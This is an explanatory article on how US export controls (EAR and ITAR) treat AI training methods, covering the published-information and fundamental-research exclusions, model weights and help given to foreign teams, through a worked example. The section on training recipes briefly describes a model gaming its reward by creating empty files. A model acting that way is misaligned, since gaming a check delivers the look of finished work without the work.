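# US Export Controls and Published AI Training Methods: The Exclusions for Public Information and Fundamental Research

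## What do US export rules control, and where does AI training know-how fit?

United States export controls are federal rules on what people may send abroad or share with foreigners. They cover goods such as machine tools, missile parts and, in recent years, the chips that train artificial intelligence (AI) models. They also cover information, so an email or a shared screen can count as an export. So can a conversation with a foreign colleague inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. The rules have two large exclusions, one for already published information and one for information that arises from fundamental research.

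Suppose a researcher at a US laboratory has worked out how to train a model to operate a computer, for example to fill in a web form or find a file. She has written a paper on the method and put code in a public repository. She also has unpublished reward code and tuning notes, as well as the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that can be combined with the model's architecture to make a working copy. A foreign team has asked her to help them get the method running. How US export rules apply to each item and to her help depends on what it is, whether it is already public, where it is going and who gets it.

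### The Commerce and State Department regimes

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian items and "dual-use" items, which have both commercial and military applications. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the regulations. Its main powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which it cites as its authority in rules such as *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

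The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and other military items. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers ITAR under the Arms Export Control Act. An export guide for staff at Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory, also lists the Treasury Department, which administers sanctions and embargoes, and two agencies that handle nuclear exports. Sanctions can block a transaction regardless of how BIS or DDTC treats the item.

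The ITAR are built around the U.S. Munitions List. Anyone who wants to export a listed "defense article" or furnish a "defense service" must first get DDTC's approval unless an exemption applies, according to *Subpart B—General Policies and Processes* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Listing an item under the ITAR is therefore nearly the same as requiring a license to export it, which is not true under the EAR.

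The rules control information as "technical data". The definition in eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data* covers information required for the design, production, operation, testing or modification of a defense article, and software directly related to one. It excludes information in the public domain and general scientific, mathematical or engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities. The textbook mathematics of machine learning seems to fall well within the exclusion for general principles.

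The ITAR also cover assistance itself. According to eCFR's *§ 120.32 Defense service*, a defense service includes assisting or training foreign persons, in the United States or abroad, in designing, developing, testing or using a defense article. The same definition lists providing controlled technical data separately. The EAR have no equally broad control on assistance and apply mainly to items, with a limited set of rules on activities such as support for weapons proliferation.

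A model that fills in web forms is not obviously a defense article, but it would more likely be one if the researcher tuned it to run a missile battery's control software. If the model's status is unclear, she can ask DDTC for a "commodity jurisdiction" determination, in which DDTC considers its form, function and performance. Although the list has no specific entry for AI models, DDTC can place a model in Category XXI if it finds that the model gives a critical military or intelligence advantage.

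### What an exporter asks, and in what order

An exporter determines early whether the ITAR applies, because an item under the State Department's exclusive control falls outside the EAR. The exporter then follows BIS's *Part 732*, a 29-step guide to using the regulations, which starts with whether the item is "subject to the EAR."

The EAR cover all commodities, software and technology ("items") in the United States, and all US-origin items wherever they are, according to BIS's *Part 734*, which defines the regulations' scope. They also cover some foreign-made items. Foreign technology mixed with *controlled* US technology is covered if the US share exceeds 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent for a few embargoed or terrorism-designated countries. For certain sensitive technologies, there is no minimum share. A foreign team that blended the researcher's notes into its own method would need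 to calculate the US share only if her notes were controlled.

BIS excludes published information, fundamental research, material that universities release in catalog courses and their teaching laboratories, information in open patents, and non-proprietary system descriptions from its export rules. If an exclusion applies, the exporter usually doesn't need to check the rules further. But BIS warns that US persons are still banned from supporting weapons proliferation, even when the technology they send is public.

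If the item is subject to the EAR, four further questions follow.

To classify an item, an exporter looks for it on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit gives one of ten categories, from nuclear materials (0) to propulsion and space vehicles (9). The letter gives one of five groups, including software (D) and technology (E). For example, ECCN 4E091, the entry for advanced model weights that BIS removed in November 2026, belonged to computers (4) and technology (E). An item that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry is classified as EAR99. Exporters may classify their own items, but a wrong classification does not excuse exporting without a required license.

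**Where is it going?** Each ECCN carries one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. The exporter usually checks those reasons against the destination in a table called the Country Chart. An X in the cell means the export needs a license unless a license exception applies. Exporters skip this step for EAR99 items.

Even an EAR99 item can be restricted because of who will receive it or what they will do with it. Of the ten "general prohibitions" in the EAR, the first three depend on the control list. The other seven cover such things as embargoed countries, people under denial orders, and forbidden end uses, and they apply to anything subject to the EAR unless BIS says otherwise.

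People new to the field often confuse being "subject to the EAR" with needing a license. The phrase means that BIS has jurisdiction, and BIS itself cautions readers against this confusion. If the researcher's tuning notes are EAR99, they are subject to the EAR, but she needs no license to email them to an ordinary civilian colleague in Norway. She may well need one to send the same file to Iran. Her published paper is outside the EAR for both recipients, though Treasury's sanctions would still require a separate check. Calling a training method "export controlled" is therefore unclear unless the speaker specifies which of these situations they mean.

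License requirements can also come from outside the control list. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the Commerce Department directed Anthropic, an AI developer, to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly separate foreign from domestic users, so it switched the models off for everyone. An exporter who finds no entry on the list still has to check whether BIS has issued an order of that kind.

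BIS amended several parts of the rules described here on November 19, 2026, through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The amendment uses "Super Intelligence" (SI), the term that an executive order substituted for "artificial intelligence". The main changes BIS lists concern data centers, chip exports, chip fabrication and the formal end of the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule. That rule created the entry for model weights, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the entry is now gone. BIS announced no change to the exclusions for published information or fundamental research.

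### What counts as technology and software

BIS's *Part 772*, the glossary of the EAR, defines "technology" as information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance or repair of an item, or for a few similar activities. The information can take any form, including a blueprint, a formula, a table, a spoken remark or something a visitor notices while looking around. "Development" covers every stage before serial production, including design research and prototype testing. Information outside the definition of "technology" is not subject to the EAR, with a minor exception for boycott rules.

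"Software" is a collection of programs fixed in a tangible medium, and a program is a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute or that can be converted into that form. A training script is plainly software. If a page of advice on how to set up the script falls under the rules at all, it does so as "technology."

Controls on technology often cover only "required" technology, which BIS defines as the portion of the information that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance. In BIS's example, a product is controlled only if it runs at 400 MHz or above. Methods A, B and C get a manufacturer to 399 MHz, and adding methods D and E gets it to 400 MHz or above. Only D and E are "required" technology, even though nobody could build the product without A, B and C.

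This might carry over to AI. If BIS listed computer-use models above some score on a test, and used this word, the generic training loop that every laboratory runs would look like method A, while the researcher's private reward code might look more like method D. It would be hard to prove that the code belongs with method D, because the parts of a training run interact and few laboratories test them one at a time.

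### What goes into a training recipe

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task. An "agent" here is a model that acts in steps. It receives a screenshot, outputs an action such as a click or some typing, and repeats this with each new screenshot until the task ends. A separate program then scores the attempt, for example 1 if the right file is in the right folder and 0 if it is not. After many attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions from high-scoring attempts become more likely and actions from low-scoring ones less likely. Formally, training searches for the weights θ that maximize the average value of R(τ), where τ is one whole attempt and R(τ) is its score. Because only R distinguishes good work from bad in that formula, a careless scoring program can ruin a training run. If the program checks only that a file with the right name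 exists, the model may learn to create empty files.

A training recipe is everything another team would need to reproduce such a run. The researcher's recipe has eight parts, which she keeps in different places.

| Part | What it is in her recipe | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | The account of the method and its results | Public |
| Code | The program that runs the attempts and updates the weights | Public repository |
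| Training environments | Simulated desktops and websites on which the model practices | Public repository |
| Data | The tasks, with some recordings of people doing them | Public repository |
| Hyperparameters | Settings fixed before a run, such as the size of each weight update | Defaults in the repository; the values that worked, in her notes |
| Reward code | The program that scores each attempt | Unpublished |
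| Weights | The trained model's numbers | The laboratory's servers |
| Personal skill | Knowing why a run is failing and what to try next | Her head |

Another team could start work from the public parts alone. Its progress would depend heavily on how much of the result came from the scoring program and the settings in her notes.

### The legal question each piece raises

The paper is information, so BIS's jurisdiction over it depends on whether she has "published" it as BIS defines the word. It is harder to say when the paper left that jurisdiction, because she sent a draft to reviewers, and perhaps showed it to a colleague abroad, months before she posted it.

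The same question arises about the software in the repository, but changes between versions complicate it. BIS notes that modifying the design of an existing item creates a new item, and that the know-how for the modified design is technology for that new item. If she keeps improving the code privately after posting it, does the public status of the old version affect the status of the new one?

Her reward code and tuning notes are not public, so she would have to rely on the exclusion for fundamental research. Whether it applies depends on the conditions she worked under and whether she intends to publish. If it doesn't apply, the code is subject to the EAR as software and the notes as technology, and she has to classify both and consider who may see them.

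Model weights are hard to classify under the export rules. A file of several billion numbers is not obviously a sequence of instructions, which would make it "software", or information about how to make or use something, which would make it "technology". BIS once put the most advanced weights in a technology entry, but that entry is gone. It is unclear whether those weights still count as technology and whether any other entry covers them.

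The last activity to consider is her help to the foreign team. Under the EAR, a "foreign person" is anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. The term also covers foreign governments and entities not organized in the United States. Her skill is not a physical good, but what she says aloud can be technology. On a call about a failing run, she might repeat a paragraph of her own paper, read out a setting from her notes, and then suggest a fix that she has never written down. Which of these statements, if any, is an export?

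## When does publishing a training method take it outside the rules?

A training method stops being subject to the EAR when the public can get it and is free to pass it on. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is "published" once it has been "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination." "Unclassified" refers to government secrecy, so a method can have an ECCN, meaning it matches an entry on the Commerce Control List, and still be unclassified.

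BIS adopted most of this wording in a 2016 final rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*. Most of the practical guidance comes from BIS's FAQ on the rule, which has the same title and year.

Publication takes a method out of BIS's jurisdiction for everyone who has a copy. Items outside that jurisdiction "are not affected by these regulations", according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. In one of the FAQ's examples, a scientist may send a paper to a foreign journal for publication without a license, even though technology in the scientist's field needs a license for every country except Canada.

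Published information is the first of six exclusions in section 734.3(b)(3). The second, for fundamental research, covers results that researchers intend to publish but haven't yet. Other exclusions can cover parts of a training method that aren't online. For example, BIS confirms in the FAQ that a professor may teach unpublished laboratory results in a university's catalog course, even to students from countries for which a license would normally be required. A company's proprietary course usually doesn't qualify for this exclusion.

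Information disclosed in a patent or published patent application is outside the rules, unless the government has put a secrecy order on the invention. BIS reasons that export controls could not restrict access to this information because anyone can take it from the public record and pass it on. The same reasoning applies to a paper on a public website. The exclusion for non-proprietary system descriptions might cover a simple diagram of the researcher's training setup, but is unlikely to cover her reward code. The sixth exclusion covers telemetry data and is not relevant to training methods.

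### The five channels

BIS introduces its list of five ways to publish with the words "such as," so a training method that reaches the public by another route can also qualify as published.

The first way to publish is through a subscription open to anyone who wants to buy the information, so a journal article behind a paywall counts as published. Copyright doesn't change this, because BIS doesn't treat it as a restriction on dissemination.

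A copy in a library or other public collection also counts as published if the public has access to it. Access controls that protect the books or the readers don't change this. But BIS considers a doctoral thesis unpublished if it is available elsewhere in a university but not readily available in its library. A technical report kept on a laboratory's internal drive would be unpublished for the same reason.

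Presenting a method at a conference can count as publishing it if the conference is open. BIS asks whether all technically qualified members of the public are eligible to attend and whether they may take notes, though organizers may ban recordings. Organizers can charge a fee in line with their costs and hold the meeting in any country. They can also select applicants by scientific competence, so even an invitation-only meeting can qualify. A private seminar for one partner company's engineers would normally not qualify, since other qualified people could not attend. A nondisclosure agreement would be a further problem, because it would limit what the engineers could pass on.

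Posting a training method on a website available to the public is enough to count as publishing it. One commenter on the 2016 rule called this a "loophole", because the site could be obscure and BIS sets no minimum time for the post to stay up. BIS kept the wording and confirmed that anything published this way is outside the EAR. A paper on arXiv, a free public server for research papers, is one of the clearest cases, even without peer review. Code in a public repository is nearly as clear. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* takes the position that open source software from the foundation's projects is "published" under section 734.7.

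The last channel covers material that isn't public yet. An author can submit a manuscript, dataset, formula, algorithm or "some other representation of knowledge" to any of these people:

- co-authors, editors or reviewers, whether American or foreign
- researchers conducting fundamental research
- organizers of open conferences

BIS treats the submission as published if the author intends the information to become public once the journal or conference accepts it. This does not apply to an attachment that the author plans to keep private.

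For at least some early readers, the researcher's paper was therefore outside BIS's jurisdiction months before she posted it, and she needed no license to send the draft to a foreign journal's reviewers. Whether the clause also covers her colleague abroad depends on his role. It covers him if he was a co-author, although it refers to co-authors, editors and reviewers "of journals, magazines, newspapers or trade publications", which less clearly describes a draft meant only for arXiv. It probably also covers him if he was doing fundamental research. An engineer at a foreign company who just wanted an early look fits neither description, so the researcher would have to rely on the fundamental research exclusion instead.

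If the journal had rejected the paper, the earlier submission still shouldn't count as an export, because the clause depends on what the author intended when she sent the draft. If she had then given up on publishing, though, she could hardly have used the clause for new recipients. Now that the paper is online, neither point matters for anyone who receives it from today, and she can read it aloud on a call with the foreign team without making an export.

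### Gated downloads and license terms

AI developers often put files behind a form or attach conditions to them, and section 734.7 is less clear about these cases. A form that releases the file to everyone who fills it in is much like a subscription open to anyone. If the developer reviews each request and approves only some, the file isn't available to the public in any ordinary sense. BIS lets conference organizers select attendees by competence, but it doesn't extend that allowance to downloads. Excluding users from certain countries also seems to keep a file from counting as published, since part of the public can't get it.

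The University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)* sets a stricter test by requiring a website open to the public "with no access controls," a phrase that isn't in section 734.7. BIS also accepts libraries that control entry for security, so a ban on all access controls is probably too strict. It is still good advice for a researcher who wants to avoid a dispute.

The test in section 734.7 is about restrictions on *dissemination*, but many AI licenses restrict *use*. Meta's policy for its Llama 4 models, for instance, forbids using them for violence or terrorism. Read literally, such a ban leaves a file published, because anyone with a copy can still give it away. But Meta's users also agree not to "allow others to use" the models for those purposes, which comes closer to limiting whom they may give a copy to. BIS's FAQ doesn't address terms like these.

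The law firm WilmerHale, in *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), expected many open-weight models to escape BIS's then-new control on model weights, "depending on the terms of their license." Another law firm, Cooley, in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), describes these licenses as increasingly customized, with limits on commercial use, volume and branding as well as rules on acceptable use. Whether publishing a model takes it outside the rules may therefore differ from one model to the next.

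The closest thing to official guidance is in the encryption rules. Magicsplat's *Export Controls (EAR) on Open Source Software* quotes section 742.15(b), under which encryption source code is publicly available even if commercial users must agree to pay a royalty on products they develop with it. If BIS took the same view of other software, a charge for commercial use would not stop a file from counting as published. But a lawyer could argue that BIS had to write this allowance for encryption because it doesn't hold in general.

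A file is not published if its license forbids redistribution, and very likely not if the license forbids passing it to people in named countries. A standard open source license lets anyone copy and share the code, so if the researcher used one and anyone can download her repository without asking, the code in it is published. The environments and data there are published too, to the extent that the EAR would have covered them at all.

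### Partial releases and later versions

Publication takes only the information it reveals outside the rules. Suppose the researcher's paper describes her simple 1-or-0 score in a sentence. The foreign team may use that sentence however it likes, but publishing it doesn't take her unpublished code for catching a model that cheats with an empty file outside the rules. If the team can rebuild that code from the paper alone, it may do so, and she has exported nothing.

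BIS makes the same distinction in the FAQ for a researcher who removes sensitive details from a paper because of security concerns. The removed details become subject to the EAR, but the rest of the methods and results do not. A paper that omits its reward code is therefore still published, but the missing code doesn't count as published just because it belongs to the same project.

Similarly, publishing one version of the code does not take later private changes outside the rules. BIS gives the example of a company that makes a switch for civil aircraft and then modifies it for a military aircraft. The technology common to both switches keeps its original classification, and only the extra technology needed for the modification gets the stricter one. The example is about classification, but the same logic applies to publication. If the researcher posted version 1 of her training code and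 has since been improving it privately, only the code carried over from version 1 counts as published. She can send version 1 to the foreign team at any time. Before she sends version 2, she has to check whether another exclusion covers the changes and, if none does, whether they need a license.

The same split runs through her hyperparameters, since only the default settings are in the repository.

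Deleting the repository probably wouldn't bring version 1 back under the EAR. The test in section 734.7 is whether someone has made the material available, and the section has no clause on withdrawal. Her position would be weaker if the code had been online for an hour and nobody had copied it, because she would be relying entirely on the rule's lack of a time limit, which the commenter complained about.

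### Publishing without permission

Section 734.7 does not require the person who publishes information to own it. A commenter on the 2016 rule pointed this out. BIS agreed that the definition does not address information "posted by someone other than the rightful owner," but said other laws and regulations cover such cases.

Suppose a colleague posted the researcher's reward code online without permission. The laboratory might have a trade secret claim against him, but it is less clear whether the code would still be subject to the EAR. Read literally, the test is only whether the public has the code and is free to share it, which suggests the code would no longer be covered. But University of Nevada, Reno's *Publicly available, public domain, and open source* interprets the rule more narrowly, so that a person can make EAR information public only if nothing, such as a nondisclosure agreement,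 restricts that person from doing so. That condition is sensible, but it isn't in the text of section 734.7. A laboratory would still be unwise to rely on the literal reading and email the leaked file abroad.

The EAR don't require the government's permission to publish either. BIS explains in the FAQ that an author with federal funding may present a paper at a foreign conference even if doing so breaks an agreement with the sponsor. The author may face penalties under the contract or other laws, but the EAR "do not restrict your ability to publish information."

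Sharing a method privately with one foreign person can violate the EAR even when publishing it to everyone does not. For example, if a researcher has accepted national security controls on government-sponsored work and then breaks them by passing the results to a foreign colleague, BIS may treat that as an export violation, which could bring criminal penalties.

One commenter observed that the definition seemed to let people remove technology from control simply by releasing it, and another warned of "the risk of intentional abuse." BIS kept the definition anyway. The EAR therefore don't require government approval before someone posts a finished paper on a training method online. Any such requirement would have to come from a contract, a secrecy classification or some other law.

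### The exceptions for encryption and firearm files

Two kinds of published material can remain subject to the EAR.

Encryption software classified under ECCN 5D002 remains subject to the EAR after publication unless it meets the conditions in section 742.15(b). Public source code is outside the EAR once the person posting it has given any notice the section requires, by emailing the code's location to BIS and a second government office. Compiled code is outside if it is public and the matching source code meets those conditions. These conditions apply only to software, so a published paper on how a cipher works follows the ordinary rule for published information. Encryption source code printed in a book is also outside the EAR, but the same code on a disk is subject to the EAR unless it meets the conditions.

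The firearm exception, which BIS added in 2020, is narrower. It covers software or technology for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver, if the item falls under one of four ECCNs. It applies only if someone has posted the file on the internet in an electronic format, such as the G-code that drives machine tools, and the file is ready to load into a 3D printer or similar equipment that would make the part. A written explanation of how to machine a receiver isn't covered.

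Neither exception applies to the researcher's repository unless it includes software that falls under 5D002. The two exceptions matter to AI mainly as precedents, because they show that BIS has kept some public files within its jurisdiction by writing narrow exceptions. Both mostly cover files that a machine can use directly. A complete training script is similar, since a team with enough chips could run it as it stands, but BIS has not written an exception for AI code.

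### "Public domain" under the ITAR

The ITAR's equivalent of "published" is "public domain," which here has nothing to do with expired copyright. CustomsMobile's *§ 120.34 Public domain* reproduces the definition, which lists eight channels, including newsstands, bookstores and second-class mail. Several of these channels are narrower than their counterparts in the EAR.

| | EAR: "published" | ITAR: "public domain" |
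|---|---|---|
| Status of the list | Examples only | No "such as"; often read as complete |
| Conferences | Open conferences in any country | Conferences in the United States |
| Internet posting | Listed | Not listed |
| Drafts sent to editors and co-authors | Listed, if the author intends to publish | Not listed |
| Public release in any other form | No approval needed | Needs approval from the responsible US agency |

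The ITAR definition of "public domain" doesn't mention the internet, which has caused disagreement. According to Export Law Blog, DDTC once took the position that online pictures were not in the public domain because of this omission. The blog mocked that reasoning, since the definition does list public libraries, and practically all of them have internet terminals. University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* counts websites without access controls as public domain. The University of Nevada, Reno is stricter and accepts only the listed channels or explicit authorization from the State Department.

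The State Department tried to update the definition in June 2015. Its proposal, *International Traffic in Arms* (2015), would have added internet posting and drafts sent to editors, and would have used almost the same test as the EAR. It would also have explicitly required approval before publication. Technical data would have entered the public domain only with authorization from DDTC, the Defense Department's Office of Security Review, the relevant government contracting body or another official with that authority. Fundamental research, patents and general principles taught in schools would not have needed approval.

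The proposal applied to readers as well as authors. Someone who passed on technical data would commit a violation only if they knew that its original release was unauthorized, but the government could inform them of this by sending a notice.

The State Department proposed the approval requirement, but BIS received thirty comments opposing it and set them aside as outside the scope of its own rule. The State Department postponed its changes to the definition, and the old list is still in force. But in 2015 the department maintained that the requirement was "not new" and only spelled out what the ITAR already required. On that view, posting a controlled defense method without approval breaks the rules today, and the method stays controlled however many people have downloaded it.

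This matters to the researcher only if her work involves a defense article. Her paper and repository describe a model that fills in web forms and finds files, and publication took both outside the EAR. If she adapted the recipe to run a missile battery's control software and posted that version, she could not rely on publication to take it outside the rules, and posting it might itself be a violation.

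## What does the fundamental research exclusion protect?

The fundamental research exclusion takes research results outside the EAR before they are published, as long as the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. It may cover a researcher's unpublished reward code and tuning notes. Without it, a university would have to check the export rules before letting a foreign doctoral student see the results of a new training run.

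### The 1985 directive

The exclusion grew out of a Cold War dispute. In the early 1980s, US officials worried that the Soviet Union was using American research to improve its weapons, and universities worried that the government would respond by restricting unclassified science. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF) sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study of the problem. The 1982 report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, is usually called the Corson report after the study's chair, Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University.

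Corson's panel concluded that a significant amount of US technology had reached the Soviet Union by many routes, and that universities and open scientific communication were a minor contributor. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), better known as National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), summarizes this conclusion. The same passage ends with a less often quoted warning that, as government, universities and industry worked more closely together, "a more significant problem may well develop."

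President Reagan's directive of September 21, 1985, made it national policy that the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible." If national security required controlling information from federally funded fundamental research, agencies were to classify it as a government secret. An agency had to decide whether to classify a project before awarding the grant. Agencies could not restrict how researchers conducted or reported unclassified work, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes."

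That last clause, on statutes, is a large exception because Congress authorizes export controls by statute. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, welcomed the directive but argued that a careful reading of it and its cover memorandum revealed a loophole, which may well be this clause.

The directive never mentions export controls. It governs how federal agencies treat research they pay for, and gives no protection to work that a company funds itself. Universities have often read it more generously. COGR's *The Goal Protecting Fundamental Research* (2001), a handout from an association of research universities, credits Reagan with establishing an exclusion from export controls in 1985. The researcher can't rely on the directive to send her notes abroad. She needs the exclusion that BIS wrote into section 734.8 of the EAR.

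### The directive's status in 2026

Later administrations have kept the policy. Replying on President George W. Bush's behalf to a letter about export controls from former defense secretary Harold Brown, national security adviser Condoleezza Rice confirmed that NSDD-189 remained in effect (the Association of American Universities holds a copy of her reply). The Defense Department issued a memorandum on the policy in 2008, and Under Secretary Ashton Carter issued a nearly identical one in 2010. An article from the First Amendment Coalition, a free-speech group, said it was unclear why Carter thought more guidance was necessary. Carter said he wanted to ensure that the department did not restrict the results of unclassified fundamental research, which suggests that some of its officials had been doing so.

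The directive, NSDD-189, still appears to be in force. The Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) uses it to define fundamental research in its *Component Decision Matrix to Inform Fundamental Research Proposal Mitigation Decisions* (2026), which staff use to judge the security risks of grant proposals. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) describes US research as open but also backs a ban on fundamental research funding for "high-risk entities."

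NSDD-189 is an instruction from a president to his agencies, so a later president could withdraw it without asking Congress. Section 734.8 is a little harder to change because BIS would have to amend a published regulation, which it hasn't done for this section since June 2016.

### How section 734.8 works

The exclusion covers technology or software that "arises during, or results from, fundamental research," if the researchers intend to publish it. A researcher has to check whether her research counts as fundamental, whether the material came out of that research, and whether she intends to publish it.

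BIS defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Research with a practical goal, such as getting a model to fill in web forms reliably, can qualify if the team works openly.

The words "arises during" matter because a training project produces much more than its findings, such as discarded versions of the reward code and notes on which settings made a run collapse.

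BIS treats material as intended for publication "to the extent that the researchers are free to publish" it without restriction, which is easier to check than a researcher's state of mind. On a literal reading, a researcher's notes qualify as long as nobody can stop her from releasing them, even if she hasn't written them up yet. Applying this to notes she never plans to release would be risky, because the exclusion still requires an intention to publish.

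Someone else may look at the work before it comes out. BIS allows three kinds of review:

- a review solely to protect patent rights, if it delays publication only temporarily
- a sponsor's review solely to check that the paper doesn't reveal proprietary information the sponsor supplied
- a federal agency's review of its own scientists' work, or the equivalent at a federally funded research and development center such as Berkeley Lab

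If a sponsor can veto the paper for a reason not on this list, the results it can block lose the exclusion. They regain it once the sponsor lifts the restriction or the restriction expires.

Government funding can come with security conditions that have the same effect. BIS's examples are an agency's right to withhold permission to publish, a ban on showing drafts to non-citizens, and a ban on foreigners taking part in the research. Results from such a project qualify only when the researchers have satisfied all of these controls and are free to publish. A general reminder in the grant about export laws or the government's right to classify information does not count as such a control.

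A researcher, institution or company can also end the protection by deciding to keep results "restricted or proprietary." The results then become subject to the EAR if they are otherwise within its scope. If the researcher's laboratory decides in March to hold back the reward code, the code comes under the rules in March. The wording applies only from the decision onward, so sending a copy to a foreign colleague in January, when she still meant to publish, shouldn't become a violation.

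BIS makes no exception for a laboratory that keeps its code private because it fears misuse. That laboratory takes on the same export obligations as one guarding a trade secret, while a laboratory that posts everything avoids them.

The exclusion could cover the model weights that came out of the project, if they count as technology or software at all and the laboratory planned to release them. A laboratory that means to keep the weights on its own servers can't use the exclusion for them.

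### Controlled inputs and catalog courses

The exclusion covers the results of research, but not everything used to produce them. In a note to section 734.8, BIS states that the exclusion doesn't apply to technology or software "subject to the EAR" that someone releases so that the research can take place. If a chip company lends a university the confidential design of a processor, the design stays subject to the EAR however open the project is, but the students' published results do not.

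Physical equipment also remains subject to export controls, because the exclusion covers only technology and software. A researcher may be free to send her reward code abroad but still need a license to ship the chips that ran it.

The owner can avoid the note's restriction only by giving the researchers the material as a draft meant for publication, which BIS treats as published. A company that wants to keep its code secret can't do this.

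The exclusion for catalog courses lets a professor teach unpublished results to foreign students, even if no one intends to publish them. It also covers an "associated teaching laboratory," so if the researcher taught at a university, her students could work with the reward code there as well as hear about it in a lecture. A private call with the foreign team would be much harder to fit into this exclusion, because the team isn't taking the course. A student who later helps on a sponsored project is no longer just receiving instruction, so the university has to check the project separately.

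### Companies and the ITAR

The directive applies to colleges, universities and laboratories, and contrasts fundamental research with "industrial development, design, production, and product utilization." BIS left both limits out of section 734.8. The section also mentions a "company" among those that may decide to restrict their results, which would make little sense if only universities could do fundamental research. A company's AI team can therefore use the exclusion for work that it is free to publish and intends to publish.

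The fundamental research exclusion in the EAR does not follow the usual division between research and development. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* describes development projects as closer to commercial use and more likely to face controls such as export rules. A team improving a computer-use product is doing development in that sense, but its chance of using the exclusion depends mostly on its publication practices.

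The ITAR version is much narrower. Fundamental research is the last of the eight ways § 120.34 lists for information to enter the "public domain", and it covers only work "at accredited institutions of higher learning in the U.S." A university project does not qualify if the university or its researchers accept restrictions on publication, or if the government funds the work and attaches specific access and dissemination controls.

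| | NSDD-189 | EAR, § 734.8 | ITAR, § 120.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Presidential policy | Regulation | Regulation |
| Who does the research | Colleges, universities and laboratories | Anyone | Accredited US higher education institutions |
| Who pays | The federal government | Anyone | Anyone |
| Effect | Agencies use classification to restrict results, apart from statutory controls | Results are not subject to the EAR | Results are not technical data |

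If the researcher works for a company and adapts her training recipe to a missile battery, she can't use the ITAR version of the exclusion, even if she plans to publish all her work. As worded, it also doesn't cover research at a national laboratory that isn't part of a university.

### Three projects

Suppose the researcher works at a university on a grant with no restrictions, and her group plans to release everything with its next paper. Her reward code and notes are already outside the EAR, months before the release. A student from any country can work on them, and she can send them to the foreign team, although she still has to check Treasury's sanctions. A sixty-day review of the draft by the university's patent office doesn't change this. If the group decides to keep the reward code for a start-up instead of releasing it, she has to classify the code before she sends it again.

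Suppose a company lends a university group its confidential training code. That code stays subject to the EAR. Before a foreign student opens it, the university has to classify it and check whether the student needs a license. If the code is EAR99, the student often won't need one. The group's own findings can still qualify for the exclusion, and the company may review the draft to make sure that its code isn't in it. But the findings could lose the exclusion if the contract lets the company block the paper because the results would help a competitor.

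The students' additions to the borrowed code came out of the research and can qualify for the exclusion if the group is free to publish them. The original code belongs to the company, so a file containing both isn't safe to send as a whole. The group could avoid this problem by keeping its additions in a separate file, if they make sense on their own.

A company team that hasn't decided whether to publish has a weaker claim to the exclusion than either university group. Many companies require approval before employees publish anything, and a researcher who needs that approval isn't "free to publish" in the ordinary sense. The undecided team therefore has reason to treat its reward code as subject to the EAR, even though nobody has formally declared it proprietary. If the company later clears the code for release, the code can qualify from then on, even before it is online. The company can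 also clear the paper and withhold the code.

Section 734.8 doesn't require a written record of the decision to publish. A company would still be wise to make a dated one before an employee shares anything with a colleague abroad. If the company never publishes the work, claiming that it probably would have is a weak defense.

### The dispute over narrowing

Members of Congress have argued for several years that openness lets China benefit from research paid for by American taxpayers. In late 2023 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party adopted a bipartisan report that proposed banning research with Chinese entities involved in military and defense research, according to Taylor (2023), an editor at the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The report also proposed requiring research institutions to get a license before using certain export-controlled items. The license proposal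 comes closest to narrowing the exclusion itself, but it targeted controlled items used in research, which the exclusion already doesn't cover.

In September 2024, two House committees called for a ban on all research collaboration with the "highest risk entities," such as those affiliated with China's military, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Panels Call for More Guardrails on Research With China* (2024).

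The main evidence in the House Select Committee on China's *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations* is a count of about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that involved Chinese partners, more than 700 of them with entities tied to China's defense research and industrial base. The count shows that these collaborations were common, but not how much China gained from them, since anyone could read the papers without having a co-author on them. The stronger argument is that co-authors also get unpublished code, knowledge of failed experiments and practical skill, which the count doesn't measure.

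In 2025 the House attached the SAFE Research Act to the annual defense bill. The act would have cut off funding to universities and researchers that partnered with "hostile foreign entities" until they had gone at least five years without those ties, according to *Research Community Responds to SAFE Research Act*, from COSSA, an association of social science organizations. University groups accepted that foreign espionage was a real threat, but AAU published their objection that the act was "problematically broad as well as duplicative of existing requirements." They also said it conflicted with research security rules Congress had already passed. AIP reported in December 2025 that negotiators had left the act out of the defense bill's final text.

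An earlier review by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, supported the universities. *Fundamental Research Security* (2019) emphasized the "significant negative impacts" of new restrictions on access to fundamental research and the country's need for foreign scientific talent. But JASON also wanted researchers to disclose more about their commitments and conflicts of interest. Disclosure would reveal a researcher's second job in China, for example, without closing the project to every foreign student.

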